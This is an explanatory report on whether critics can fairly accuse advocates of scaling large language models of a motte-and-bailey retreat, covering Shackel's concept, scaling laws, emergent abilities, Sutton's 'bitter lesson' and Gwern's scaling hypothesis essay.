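# Motte-and-bailey charges against advocates of scaling large language models

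## What the charge alleges and what it must show

A motte-and-bailey charge, named after a type of medieval castle, is the accusation that someone promotes a bold claim, defends only a modest one when challenged, and then returns to the bold one. Critics of the artificial intelligence industry bring this charge, or something close to it, against advocates of scaling, the practice of building ever larger language models and training them on more data with more computing power. The critics say that advocates promise scaling alone will lead to general intelligence, but under pressure defend only the much safer view that bigger models keep getting better.

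One compact example dates from August 2025. On Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, readers were arguing about the article *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* (2025). The "bitter lesson" is the computer scientist Rich Sutton's maxim that general methods which exploit computation end up beating methods that build in human knowledge. A pseudonymous commenter suggested that people repeat the maxim so often because its meaning slides, and listed four things they take it to mean:

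- General-purpose algorithms that scale will beat algorithms that don't.
- The simplest general-purpose algorithm that scales will win, at least over time.
- Neural networks will win.
- Large language models will reach artificial general intelligence "with just more resources".

The commenter called this a "slippery slope or moot-and-castle argument", and another user supplied the usual name. The comment is weak evidence about any particular person, because the writer is anonymous, names no advocate, and describes only the meanings "people" assign, so the four readings may come from four different groups. It is still a useful example of the complaint because the readings at the top and bottom of the list differ so much. Sutton himself has not settled whether language models illustrate his maxim. In slides on the subject, Anna Rogers (2026) quotes him calling it "an interesting question",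 since such models also take in a great deal of human knowledge.

The castle phrase seems to appear mostly in forum comments like this one, and critics who sign their names tend to put things differently. Gary Marcus (2025), a professor emeritus at New York University and probably the best-known sceptic, wrote in *Fortune* that investors had put roughly half a trillion dollars behind the idea of reaching general intelligence "simply by adding more and more data and GPUs" (GPUs are the chips that do the training). He attacks the bold claim directly and does not accuse anyone of retreating from it. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) come nearer to the charge in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, where they write that advocates "often mean two distinct claims", one a technical regularity about prediction error and the other a practical claim about what the models can do. This ambiguity does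 not by itself show that advocates retreat from the practical claim to the technical one.

In this report, the modest claim is that adding computing power, data and parameters keeps lowering a language model's prediction error and generally makes it more useful. The bold claim is that enlarging existing language models, with no major new idea, is enough to reach artificial general intelligence. Many positions lie in between, such as the view that scale plus a few further ideas will achieve it. Someone who has held one of these positions all along does not retreat by defending it.

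### Language models, loss and computing power

A large language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, usually a word or part of a word. To write a paragraph, the program predicts the next piece, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin give the example of "the cat jumped on the", from which a reader can infer a good deal about what comes next. The predictions depend on the model's parameters, which are adjustable numbers inside the program. "Large" refers to the number of parameters, now commonly billions or more.

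Training sets those numbers. The parameters start out random, so the first predictions are worthless. The model predicts the next piece of some real text, a formula scores the prediction against the actual text, and a learning algorithm slightly adjusts the parameters in the direction that would have improved the score. The computer repeats this an enormous number of times. No human needs to label anything, because the text already contains the correct next piece. Researchers call this first and traditionally largest stage pretraining, and developers follow it with further stages that shape how the model converses and solves problems.

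A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text, so lower is better. In the standard version, the loss on one piece is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the piece that came next. A model that gave it a probability of one half has a loss of about 0.69, one that gave it a tenth has a loss of about 2.3, and one that was certain and right has a loss of zero. Researchers average this over a lot of text that they held back from training, so that a model can't get a low loss by memorising. They have also fitted formulas, called scaling laws, that relate the loss to a model's size, its data and the computing power used in training. A low loss shows that a model predicts text well, but it doesn't by itself show that the model can run a laboratory or plead a case. Much of the quarrel over scaling is about how far anyone can infer such abilities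 from the loss.

Computing power, or "compute", is the amount of calculation that goes into a model. During pretraining it grows roughly with the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of text, so doubling both requires about four times as much. Scaling therefore costs a lot of money, so disputes about what it can achieve are also about investment.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI system about as capable as people across the whole range of intellectual tasks. Some people use the term for a system that could do most paid office work, others for one that can learn any new skill as readily as a person can. The definition matters for the charge because an advocate who quietly settles for a weaker one can repeat the bold claim in the same words and mean much less by it.

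### The castle and its history

In his 2005 paper *The Vacuity of Postmodernist Methodology*, the philosopher Nicholas Shackel labelled the rhetorical manoeuvres that he thought postmodernist writers relied on. He was open about his polemical purpose and offered the labels as additions to "a vocabulary of dismissal". One of them was the motte-and-bailey doctrine, named after a type of castle. The motte is a stone tower on a mound, so dark and dank that nobody would choose to live there. The bailey is the pleasant land around it, protected only by a ditch or similar barrier. When there are too many attackers for the ditch to stop, the inhabitants retreat to the tower until the attackers give up, then return to the land. For Shackel, the bailey stands for propositions that their proponents want but can't easily defend, and the motte for propositions that they can defend but don't much want.

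Shackel's main example is Michel Foucault on truth. Foucault wrote that truth "is already power", which sounds like a radical discovery. He also wrote that by "truth" one should understand a system of ordered procedures for producing and circulating statements. Shackel replaces "truth" with this definition in the exciting passages, which leaves rather ordinary remarks about institutions. The same substitution works on slogans about scaling. According to Marcus, "Scale is all you need" was the movement's motto and could be bought on a T-shirt. If it means "scale is all you need to lower the loss", it is close to the modest claim. One can then check which reading the speaker's other statements require.

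Most people now call the motte-and-bailey a fallacy, a usage Shackel objected to in a September 2014 post on the University of Oxford's Practical Ethics blog. Shackel argued that a fallacy is an invalid argument, while a doctrine is a body of propositions and not an argument. Equivocation is a shift in the meaning of a term that ought to stay fixed, but people can move from a doctrine's bold propositions to its modest ones without changing what any word means. A motte-and-bailey doctrine does make fallacies easy to commit, however. The crudest has the form "Motte, therefore Bailey". Applied to scaling, it would be the argument that because the loss keeps falling as developers add computing power, enlarging the models will produce general intelligence. The premise may be true, but the conclusion needs much more support.

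Because of this distinction, Shackel thinks one may criticise different people who declare their adherence to the same doctrine, even if no single one of them made both moves. He chose the word "doctrine" because of the difference between propositions and arguments, but journalists have sometimes explained it more loosely. RealClearInvestigations (2020), for example, said he uses it because the strategy includes a whole range of fallacies and feints, which fairly describes how people exploit such doctrines.

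The term would probably have stayed in philosophy departments without the blogger Scott Alexander. By the time of Shackel's 2014 post, it had already seen what he called a flurry of use in ethics, politics and religion. That November Alexander published *All In All, Another Brick In The Motte* on his blog, Slate Star Codex. He considered helping to popularise the term one of the better things he had done there, but he thought he had explained it poorly before, so he offered a clearer explanation. Shackel added a link to it beneath his own post, and within weeks a writer at Econlib (2014), an economics site, quoted Alexander's examples and proposed another. Six years later RealClearInvestigations reported on the phrase as a weapon in political argument.

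In casual use, people often apply the phrase "motte-and-bailey" to anyone who falls back from a strong statement to a weaker one. This leaves out the later return to the strong statement. Without that return there is little to object to, since a reasonable person falls back on meeting a good counterargument. Careful accounts include it. Heterodox Academy, an American academic organisation, describes the inhabitants going back to the more pleasant and productive bailey, secure in the knowledge that the tower will protect them from another attack.

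### Four conditions

The list of what a critic would have to establish is a reconstruction from Shackel's description, which he did not present as a test.

1. *The party asserted the bold claim.* The bailey is territory that its owners want and occupy. If the critic has merely imputed the bold claim to them, the critic is attacking a straw man.
2. *Under challenge, the party substituted the modest claim.* This is the withdrawal to the tower. The challenge has to concern the bold claim, and the party has to offer the modest one as if it were an answer.
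3. *The party conceded nothing.* The inhabitants retreat in order to keep the land. Someone who admits that the bold claim was wrong, or unsupported, has given the land up.
4. *The party afterwards relied on the bold claim again.* In Shackel's words, the defenders "repossess the desired territory when the refutation is not in immediate evidence."

Alexander's example of the quack doctor, as Econlib quotes it, meets all of these conditions. A healer tells the sick that his remedy will cure cancer. When critics confront him with evidence that it doesn't work, he answers that people need hope and that even a placebo can relieve stress and help patients feel cared for. This is often true, which makes it a good motte. He never says that the remedy fails to cure cancer. Once the critics leave him alone, he goes back to telling less knowledgeable patients that it will.

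The charge would fail if the story were slightly different. If the healer had only ever sold comfort, and a hostile journalist had supplied the word "cure", there would be no bailey. If he took the word off the label after the confrontation and told his old patients why, he might owe them refunds, but he would no longer be doing what the charge describes. If he said nothing more about cancer, the critic could fairly call him evasive but couldn't show that he had gone back to claiming a cure.

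To meet these conditions for scaling, a critic needs dated statements from an identifiable person or organisation, including at least one exchange in which somebody challenged the bold claim. If an interviewer asks only whether bigger models are still improving, replying with the modest claim isn't evasive. The return to the bold claim is likely to be the hardest part to document, because it requires a further statement, made after the challenge, that depends on that claim. Spending can't substitute for such a statement. A company that commits billions to larger models may be betting on AGI, but it may equally expect slightly better models to sell well, which requires only the modest claim. The Hacker News comment falls far short of this standard because it lists readings of a maxim without showing anyone moving between them.

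### Faults that look similar

Several other faults resemble a motte-and-bailey, and so do two habits that aren't faults. The examples below are invented except where a name is given.

The motte-and-bailey fallacy is most closely related to equivocation, in which a word changes its meaning partway through an argument. An example is "Scaling works, and whatever works will get us to AGI, so scaling will get us to AGI." The first "works" means that the loss goes down, while the second means something like "achieves general intelligence". Shackel calls single sentences that trade on a double meaning "Troll's Truisms" and treats them as the simplest kind of motte-and-bailey doctrine. His example is "morality is socially constructed", which is trivially true of people's beliefs about right and wrong but would be startling if true of right and wrong themselves. An advocate can also retreat without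 equivocating, by moving from one clear sentence to a plainly different one, so that no word changes its meaning.

Moving the goalposts means changing the standard of proof for a claim while the claim itself stays the same. For example, a sceptic might say that a machine must win a mathematics medal before anyone can credit it with reasoning, then ask for an original theorem once a machine wins one. Advocates can do this too, for instance by lowering the standard for AGI until a product they already sell meets it.

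"No true Scotsman" protects a generalisation by redefining its subject so that counterexamples no longer count. For example, someone says that properly scaled models don't make elementary errors in arithmetic. When a colleague points to a very large model that does, the speaker replies that it can't have been properly scaled. The speaker keeps the bold generalisation but empties it of content, rather than retreating to a more modest claim.

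Hedging a claim from the start differs from retreating to a weaker one when challenged. A researcher who says "I think there's a 30 percent chance that enlarging these models is enough" and repeats the 30 percent when an opponent presses her has not changed her position. Dates help distinguish the two, since a qualification that first appears after the challenge looks much less like a hedge. The size of the audience also matters. If the 30 percent appears only in a technical appendix while the keynote speech promises AGI, the hedge may itself be the motte, the modest claim she can fall back on when challenged.

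Open revision means giving up an earlier claim and saying so, as in "In 2021 I thought that making the models bigger would be enough, and I no longer do." This can be embarrassing, and it is fair to ask the speaker what became of the decisions that rested on the old view, but it is also how people ought to behave when evidence turns against them. Critics of scaling sometimes confuse open revision with a motte-and-bailey. Marcus, for one, tends to speak of concession and retrenchment, but an opponent who has conceded a claim has given it up, while a motte-and-bailey requires holding on to it. The critic has to decide which of the two a given person was doing at a given time.

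### Why a sound charge would leave the bold claim open

Even if a critic proves all four conditions with dates and quotations, that seems to show very little about whether enlarging language models will lead to AGI. The conditions concern how somebody argued, while the bold claim is about what larger models would be able to do. Someone can defend a true belief evasively, out of laziness or because the honest defence would take too long, and someone who is always candid can still be wrong.

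Shackel calls the diagnosis "invariably fatal", but he says it exposes that the doctrine survived only by moving back and forth between the two positions. To show that the bold position is false, he gives a separate argument. He reads Foucault's theory at full strength, as holding that a statement is true if and only if society manufactures the belief in it. Any theory of truth has to allow that "the sun revolves around the earth" is true if and only if the sun revolves around the earth. Society once manufactured that belief, so the theory implies that the sun revolved around the earth at the time, which is absurd. This refutation would work just as well against an author who had never retreated from the bold position.

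A critic of scaling needs evidence that making models larger doesn't improve an ability that general intelligence requires, or that the important gains came from new ideas rather than size. Such evidence may be hard to get. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin point out that the weak version of the scaling hypothesis, on which error falls with computing power along a predictable curve, is easy to test because the curve could flatten. They find it uninteresting on its own, because people care about the curve only for what it may imply about abilities. They consider the strong version, on which new abilities emerge unexpectedly as error falls, unfalsifiable in its present form because its proponents don't say in advance which abilities will appear or when. Even the strong version is milder than the bold claim, since a model could acquire many unexpected abilities and still fall well short of AGI.

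The modest claim gives the bold one some support, because the bold claim would be in serious trouble if the loss stopped falling however much computing power developers added. But evidence that the loss keeps falling does not establish the bold claim. A sound charge would show that an advocate had treated it as if it did, and had used the reliability of the scaling curves in place of an argument about general intelligence that nobody had given. Readers who believed the bold claim on that advocate's word would then have reason to be less confident in it, but not to conclude that it is false.

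## The claims between falling loss and general intelligence

At least five separate claims lie between a falling loss curve and general intelligence, and people use the word "scaling" for all of them. From the safest to the boldest, they are:

1. Adding computing power, data and parameters lowers a language model's loss along a predictable curve.
2. As the loss falls, scores on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding rise.
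3. Larger models keep acquiring abilities that smaller models lacked.
4. Larger language models, together with some further ideas, will reach AGI.
5. Enlarging existing language models, with no major new idea, is enough to reach AGI.

The modest claim covers the falling loss and, more loosely, the rising test scores. The bold claim is the last on the list. Each claim after the first needs a premise that the evidence for the previous claim doesn't supply, so a person can consistently accept the loss curves and reject all the later claims.

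### What the scaling laws predict

The best-known curves come from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, most of whom worked at OpenAI. They trained models of the transformer design, now the standard neural network for text, with anything from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion. The training text came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and ranged from 22 million to 23 billion tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and predicts). The loss followed a power law, a curve on which multiplying the input by some factor always multiplies the output by the same corresponding factor. For computing power, the law is:

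L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.050

L is the loss, C is the computing power used in training, and C₀ is a constant fitted to the data. The law assumes that developers divide the computing power sensibly between a bigger model and more text. Kaplan and colleagues fitted similar laws for cases where only the number of parameters (exponent 0.076) or only the amount of data (exponent 0.095) limits the model's performance.

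With an exponent of 0.05, loss falls slowly as computing power grows. Ten times the computing power multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, so a model with a loss of 3.0 would improve by about 11 per cent, to 2.67. The probability it assigns to the correct next token would typically rise from about 5 per cent to about 7 per cent. Another tenfold increase would cut the remaining loss by 11 per cent. Halving the original loss would take about a million times the computing power.

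Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of the curve flattening, but they wrote that it must eventually do so because nobody can predict text perfectly. For example, a sentence that begins "My sister's name is" has many reasonable endings. They estimated that their own laws would break down at around a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, where the law for computing power would predict a lower loss than the law for data allows. They put the loss at that point at about 1.7 and warned that their estimates of the parameter and token counts could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction.

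Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, built this limit into the formula. They worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and fitted the loss of more than 400 models to a sum of three terms:

L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The second term is the loss added by limited model size, and the third is the loss added by limited training data. Both shrink towards zero as N and D grow. The first term, 1.69, is constant. Hoffmann and colleagues interpret it as the entropy of natural text, the loss that an ideal predictor would still have.

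DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, for which the formula gives a loss of about 1.99. Chinchilla, also from DeepMind, used roughly the same computing power but had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which gives about 1.94. Increasing Chinchilla's computing power tenfold, with the increase split equally between model size and data, would lower the loss to about 1.86. That is a fall of 4 per cent in the total but nearly 30 per cent in the part above 1.69, so a writer can make the same progress look slow or fast by choosing which figure to quote.

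The comparison also shows that "bigger" only loosely describes what helps. Kaplan and colleagues had advised using most of any extra computing power to make models bigger. With ten times the computing power, they recommended a model 5.5 times as big, trained on only 1.8 times as much text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) connects that advice with very large models such as GPT-3. Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and data should grow at the same rate, and their model outperformed its predecessor at a quarter of the size.

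*Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, fitted the same three-term formula to a partial reconstruction of Hoffmann and colleagues' data. It got substantially different numbers and found that the published ones described the data poorly, so the decimals above are only illustrations. Nobody seems to know why the loss follows a power law. Kaplan and colleagues admitted that they had no solid theory of it, and *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) still describes the question as open. Without a theory, the case that the curve will continue rests on the fact that it has continued so far. For it to continue, developers must also keep finding enough good text, and the formula doesn't show how much text there is.

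No symbol in either formula stands for an ability or for AGI. If N and D were infinite, Hoffmann and colleagues' formula would give a loss of 1.69, meaning that the model predicted this kind of text as well as anything could, but what else the model could do cannot be inferred from the formula.

### From loss to test scores

Sceptics of scaling often object at this point that the laws describe only how well a model predicts text. Researchers also express this as perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between. (A loss of 3.0 is a perplexity of about 20.) The sceptics argue that almost nobody who uses a language model cares about its perplexity. Users want to know whether it can translate a contract or find the bug in a program, and no comparable law describes when such abilities appear. On this view, people use the regularity of the curves to support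 a forecast about something the curves don't measure.

This is a good argument, and Kaplan and colleagues allowed for it. They wrote that it would be important to investigate whether continued improvement in the loss translates into improvement on relevant language tasks. They found that a model's loss on other kinds of text, such as books and Wikipedia, fell in parallel with its loss on the text it had trained on, but this finding also concerns loss rather than performance on tasks.

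An advocate who argues from falling loss to rising scores therefore needs the premise that whatever lowers the loss also improves performance on tasks people care about. The best reply to the sceptics is that, in practice, lower loss has usually come with better performance. Chinchilla's predicted loss is only about 3 per cent lower than Gopher's, but it averaged 67.5 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, more than seven points above Gopher. Chinchilla had no special training in subjects such as virology or jurisprudence, yet it did better than Gopher on about fifty of the subjects. It did worse on four, including college mathematics and formal logic.

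*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) provides more systematic support. When the mix of training text stayed the same, models with the same loss had similar abilities across a wide variety of tasks, even when the researchers varied the number of parameters and the amount of data, or randomised the architecture. Loss therefore reveals a good deal about what a model can do. However, the curve relating loss to ability differed greatly from task to task, and on some tasks a lower loss didn't always mean a better score.

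The condition about the training text matters too. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) points out that models trained with equal computing power on different text can perform differently on the same task. A developer who chooses the text well can therefore get a more capable model from the same computing power. So when a new model does better, an outsider who doesn't know what text it was trained on can't easily attribute the improvement to scale.

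Researchers have also tried to forecast individual test scores, with mixed results. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined existing data and found a close linear relationship between pretraining loss and suitably transformed task performance in only 39 per cent of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to the experimental setting could completely change the trend. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) also reports that some tasks improve steadily with scale while others level off or get worse. It proposes training a neural network to make the forecasts instead of relying on a single formula. Across 66 tasks, the network's accuracy forecasts were off by an average of 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for the usual S-shaped formula.

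Researchers at Apple were more optimistic. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skipped the loss and predicted accuracy directly from computing power. They ran 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters and tested them on twelve benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Their formula is:

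−log(Q) = A / C^α

Q is the share of questions answered correctly, adjusted for lucky guesses on multiple-choice tests, and A and α are constants fitted separately for each benchmark. On a hypothetical benchmark where tenfold computing power halves the left-hand side of the formula, a model that scores 6 per cent would score 25 per cent with ten times the computing power, 50 with a hundred times, 71 with a thousand times and 84 with ten thousand times. The score rises faster at first and later slows down, even though the formula is smooth.

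Krajewski and colleagues fitted the constants on smaller training runs and forecast the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much computing power. The error averaged about two percentage points and was highest, at 5.6 points, on a set of school mathematics problems. They also cite OpenAI's GPT-4 report, which describes forecasting the model's performance on a coding test from runs that used a thousandth of the computing power.

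These findings probably conflict less than they seem to. Krajewski and colleagues held the training recipe nearly constant, whereas Lourie and colleagues pooled results from many different settings. A laboratory that knows its own recipe may well be able to forecast its next model's scores on familiar tests, while an outsider who extrapolates from published results often can't. But two features of the Apple work limit its relevance to general intelligence. The formula assumes that every score approaches 100 per cent given enough computing power, so a good fit over a limited range can't show that models will get there. The researchers do offer a version with a lower ceiling, meant for benchmarks that contain faulty questions. They also left out runs that scored less than five points above chance, because those results were too noisy, so the forecasts apply to abilities that a smaller model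 already has to some degree.

### Whether new abilities keep appearing

The usual evidence that larger models acquire new abilities is a set of charts on which small models score almost nothing and a large one suddenly does well. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. They concluded that nobody could predict such abilities just by extrapolating from smaller models. They said emergence raises the question of whether further scaling could expand the range of abilities, but they didn't promise that it would.

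Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the jumps come mostly from the scoring. Suppose the answer to a sum has five digits, each digit is one token, and the answer gets credit only if all five are right. If a model gets each digit right with probability p, and the digits are independent, it gets credit with probability p^5. Models with p of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.95 then score about 3, 33 and 77 per cent, which on a chart looks like an ability switching on. But if the score is the number of wrong digits, the same three models average 2.5, 1 and 0.25 mistakes, which looks like steady progress. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that digits aren't independent, but the simplified model reproduces the shape of the published charts.

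They then tested this on four sizes of GPT-3, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, by having the models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. Exact accuracy jumped as the models got larger, but the number of wrong tokens fell smoothly. With a larger set of test questions, even the smallest model did better than chance, so it had appeared to score zero only because it was asked too few questions. They also found that more than 92 per cent of the abilities other researchers had labelled emergent on BIG-Bench, a large collection of test tasks, appeared under just two all-or-nothing scoring methods, exact match and multiple choice.

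According to Quanta Magazine, other scientists pointed out that the work by Schaeffer and colleagues doesn't fully dispel the idea of emergence. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists tasks, such as modular arithmetic and some kinds of translation, on which performance still jumps under more forgiving scoring. It also questions the formula that Schaeffer and colleagues used to screen BIG-Bench for jumps. Four models that scored 5, 10, 20 and 90 per cent would fall below the threshold, although most people would call the rise from 20 to 90 a jump.

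A more direct challenge comes from *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), which compares test results with the models' loss. Scores on MMLU and on C-Eval, a similar exam in Chinese, began to improve only once the loss fell below a certain level. The same threshold appeared with the Brier score, a continuous measure based on the probabilities that the model gives to each option. Schaeffer and colleagues had found that the jumps in another family of models disappeared under this measure.

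Experiments on small models also suggest that scoring doesn't explain every jump. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), researchers trained models to do addition from different random starting points, and the results fell into separate clusters even on a continuous measure. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes on several continuous measures at once. Scoring probably explains a large share of the published jumps but not all of them, although small models doing addition are weak evidence about the largest models.

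Neither outcome helps an advocate of the bold claim much. If Schaeffer and colleagues are right, abilities grow gradually, and forecasters can extend the curve for a task that models already do a little. Schaeffer told Stanford's institute for human-centred AI that bigger models do perform better but that there is no evidence "that the whole is greater than the sum of its parts." If the jumps are real, larger models may do things nobody foresaw, but nobody can say which or when. In both cases, the claim that new abilities will *keep* appearing needs a further premise, that they won't stop before models can do everything people can. Some sceptics think they will stop, because they suspect that models mainly learn tasks already represented in their training text. If so, extra text stops helping once it contains no new kinds of task.

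Rushing and Gomez-Lavin call the strong scaling hypothesis unfalsifiable, partly because researchers don't yet have tests that really measure a machine's cognitive abilities. Without them, researchers can't check whether new abilities emerge as error falls. Intelligence tests work on people because those who do well on one reasoning task tend to do well on others, which suggests that the scores reflect a common underlying ability. Commentators had credited GPT-4 with an IQ of 150 and Claude 3 with 100, but the models' results lacked this pattern, so Rushing and Gomez-Lavin call such scores effectively meaningless. They suggest that researchers announce in advance which abilities they expect at which scale.

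Krajewski and colleagues partly meet this demand, since their formula gives a number that results from the next model could prove wrong. But they fitted it only to runs that already scored above chance, so it forecasts how much a known ability will improve. The strong hypothesis is about abilities that haven't appeared yet, and for those the criticism still seems right.

### From abilities to AGI

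The claim that scale plus further ideas will reach AGI requires that the missing ideas exist, that somebody will find them, and that they will build on large language models instead of replacing them. Hoffmann and colleagues got a better model from the same computing budget by changing the training recipe, which shows that ideas and computing power can work together. But that was a modest refinement, and it is little evidence that more refinements of the same kind would be enough to close the remaining gap.

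This claim is vague because "some further ideas" can mean almost anything. Someone who expects two small improvements to the training method can accept it, and so can someone who expects a discovery as important as the neural network. Unless the speaker says which ideas are missing, or at least how big they are, no failure of a larger model will count against the claim. A speaker can also switch from the bold claim to this one without anyone noticing, because both begin with larger language models and end with AGI.

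Because the bold claim can't rely on the new ideas, it needs an argument that predicting text well enough amounts to general intelligence. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin describe the usual argument, which they call the compression hypothesis. A model can't memorise text it has never seen, so it must find compact regularities in the text it has seen to predict new text well. The most compact account of the text would include the things that produced it, such as physical events and people's reasoning. They cite Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, who argued that a model can predict text well only if it understands the reality behind the text.

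Rushing and Gomez-Lavin cite an experiment in which a model trained on records of the board game Othello built an internal representation of the board and used it to choose moves. They take this to suggest that language models can sometimes build something like a simulation. But Othello is played on 64 squares under fixed rules, and the experiment falls far short of showing that a model could learn every intellectual task that people can do.

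Even if the compression hypothesis is true, the bold claim depends on where along the loss curve the abilities appear. By Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, Chinchilla was already within about 0.25 of the irreducible loss. Most of the abilities that matter may appear only as a model closes that remaining gap. Kaplan and colleagues raised this possibility when they suggested that even a small decrease in the distance to the irreducible loss might represent a significant boost in ability. Or some abilities may help so little in predicting ordinary text that a model could get very close to the irreducible loss without them. Nobody has measured this, and the loss alone can't show which possibility is true because both are compatible with the same curve.

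### What "The Bitter Lesson" says

Advocates of scaling often appeal to *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a short essay by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (the study of systems that learn by trial and error from rewards). Sutton draws his maxim from 70 years of AI research and gives four examples. In chess, programs that relied on massive search beat programs built around human understanding of the game. In Go, programs that combined massive search with learning through self-play did the same. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat methods built on human knowledge of words and the vocal tract. In computer vision, learned networks replaced methods that researchers had designed to look for edges and shapes. Each time, building in human knowledge helped at first but later held back progress.

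Sutton claims in his essay that methods which can use ever more computation tend to beat methods which can't, and he names search and learning as the two that seem to scale without limit. He doesn't mention large language models, scaling laws or AGI, and he doesn't say that any existing method will suffice if made bigger. One could accept his whole argument and still think that language models are the wrong thing to scale. He even expresses a wish that fits awkwardly with language models, since he wants agents that can make discoveries for themselves rather than ones with people's existing discoveries built in.

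Rogers (2026), in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, distinguishes a "hard" reading of the "bitter lesson" essay, that scale is all you need, from a "soft" reading, that approaches relying on human knowledge have historically lost to approaches relying on computation. The essay's text supports the soft reading. Rogers adds that a model of language can hardly avoid depending on human knowledge, because human knowledge is a large part of what it models. Although a program can generate its own experience in games like Go, it can't generate the facts that go into a summary.

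In a September 2025 interview, *Richard Sutton*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel told Sutton that people had used the essay to justify scaling up language models. Sutton doubted whether the models are a case of the bitter lesson. He agreed that they are a way of using massive computation, but he expected systems that learn from experience rather than from people to perform much better. If that happened, he said, it would be another instance of the lesson, with language models as the method that was outperformed.

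Sutton also rejected the idea behind the compression hypothesis. Patel suggested that to imitate trillions of tokens of internet text, a language model would have to build a model of the world. Sutton replied that the people being imitated have such a model, but that imitating them doesn't give you one. In his view, language models can predict what a person would say but not what will happen.

Patel then asked why one couldn't start with a language model and add learning from experience, which is close to the claim that scale plus further ideas will reach AGI. Sutton accepted that nothing in principle rules this out. But he said that in every earlier case, starting from human knowledge had turned out badly in practice, because researchers became locked into it and lost to people with more scalable methods. His argument rests on about four historical examples, and language models may be an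 exception. Still, an advocate who cites the essay to support the bold claim is citing an author who doubts that language models are the right starting point.

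## Who asserted that scale alone is enough

Sutton never made the bold claim that scale alone is enough, so a critic who wants to bring a motte-and-bailey charge has to find someone who did. Likely candidates are the essayist Gwern Branwen, the DeepMind researcher Nando de Freitas, the graduate student Ethan Caballero and Elon Musk. A critic could also cite the slogan "scale is all you need", though it has no single owner. Each of the four people said something between 2020 and 2024 that sounds like the bold claim when quoted alone. Their surrounding remarks were usually milder, and they made them before anyone had objected.

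### Gwern's essay on GPT-3

In May 2020 OpenAI announced GPT-3, a language model with more than a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2. It could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, although nobody had designed it to. Gwern's *The Scaling Hypothesis*, dated 28 May 2020, was an early attempt to interpret this. Gwern, who writes under a pseudonym, has since added to the essay, including some passages with later dates, so a quotation from it isn't always evidence of what he thought in May 2020.

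Gwern uses the phrase "blessings of scale" for the observation that many faults of neural networks disappear when researchers make the networks very large and train them on a lot of data. The scaling hypothesis, as he defines it, treats these blessings as "the secret of AGI". Intelligence would then be nothing more than simple units and simple learning rules, applied to varied experience on a scale that nobody could yet afford. He distinguishes two versions:

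- On the strong version, once researchers have an architecture that scales, they can simply train ever larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge by itself.
- On the weak version, which he attributes to DeepMind, researchers must still invent the right algorithms piece by piece, roughly copying a mammal's brain, although each piece can then be scaled up.

The strong version is the closest of these statements to the bold claim. It requires researchers to find a scalable architecture first, but Gwern's examples, self-attention (the transformer's central mechanism) and convolutions (long used for images), already existed. He also sides with the people who believed the hypothesis, writing that he had once been highly sceptical of them but "I was wrong and they were right". Still, the hypothesis is about neural networks learning from diverse experience, not language models in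 particular, and he calls it increasingly plausible rather than proven.

Gwern asks whether GPT is part of AGI and answers, "Not the whole picture, but a big part." He describes GPT-3 as an idiot savant of text with an obsolete design, and expects large models of this kind to become components that developers plug into other systems. In one such system he imagines, a transformer a hundred times larger, trained on video and robotics as well as text, would be the backbone of an agent that learns and plans like MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. This belongs with the middle claims because it combines language models with further ideas. However, researchers already had most of those ideas in 2020, so Gwern was proposing a large feat of engineering rather than a discovery. I would place him near the top of the middle range, just short of the bold claim.

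A defender could also cite a passage headed "Reasons for doubt", but it qualifies Gwern's view less than an excerpt would suggest, because it mostly describes doubts that GPT-3 had weakened. Gwern writes there that he never found the case for pretraining convincing because it felt too much like a magic trick. He thought the method might need more text than exists, vastly larger models, or an entirely different architecture before a model could handle abstraction. He then says that pretraining apparently would have worked fine.

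A calculation in his footnotes is a more serious qualification. Gwern guesses that a person's loss on GPT-3's kind of text would be about half of GPT-3's, or 0.86 against 1.73. He then extends the fitted curve:

L = 2.57 × C^−0.048

C is the amount of computation used in training, in units of one petaflop per second sustained for a day. GPT-3 used 3,640 of these units, and reaching a loss of 0.86 would take about 2.2 million times more. Gwern estimates this would cost roughly $10 trillion at 2020 prices, falling to about $1 billion by 2038 if efficiency kept improving at its recent rate. He calls the extrapolation irresponsible, and the human figure is a guess. He also asks what larger models would learn on the way there. His answer, which is more cautious than his line about the secret of AGI, is that he doesn't know and that, as far as he knows, nobody else does either.

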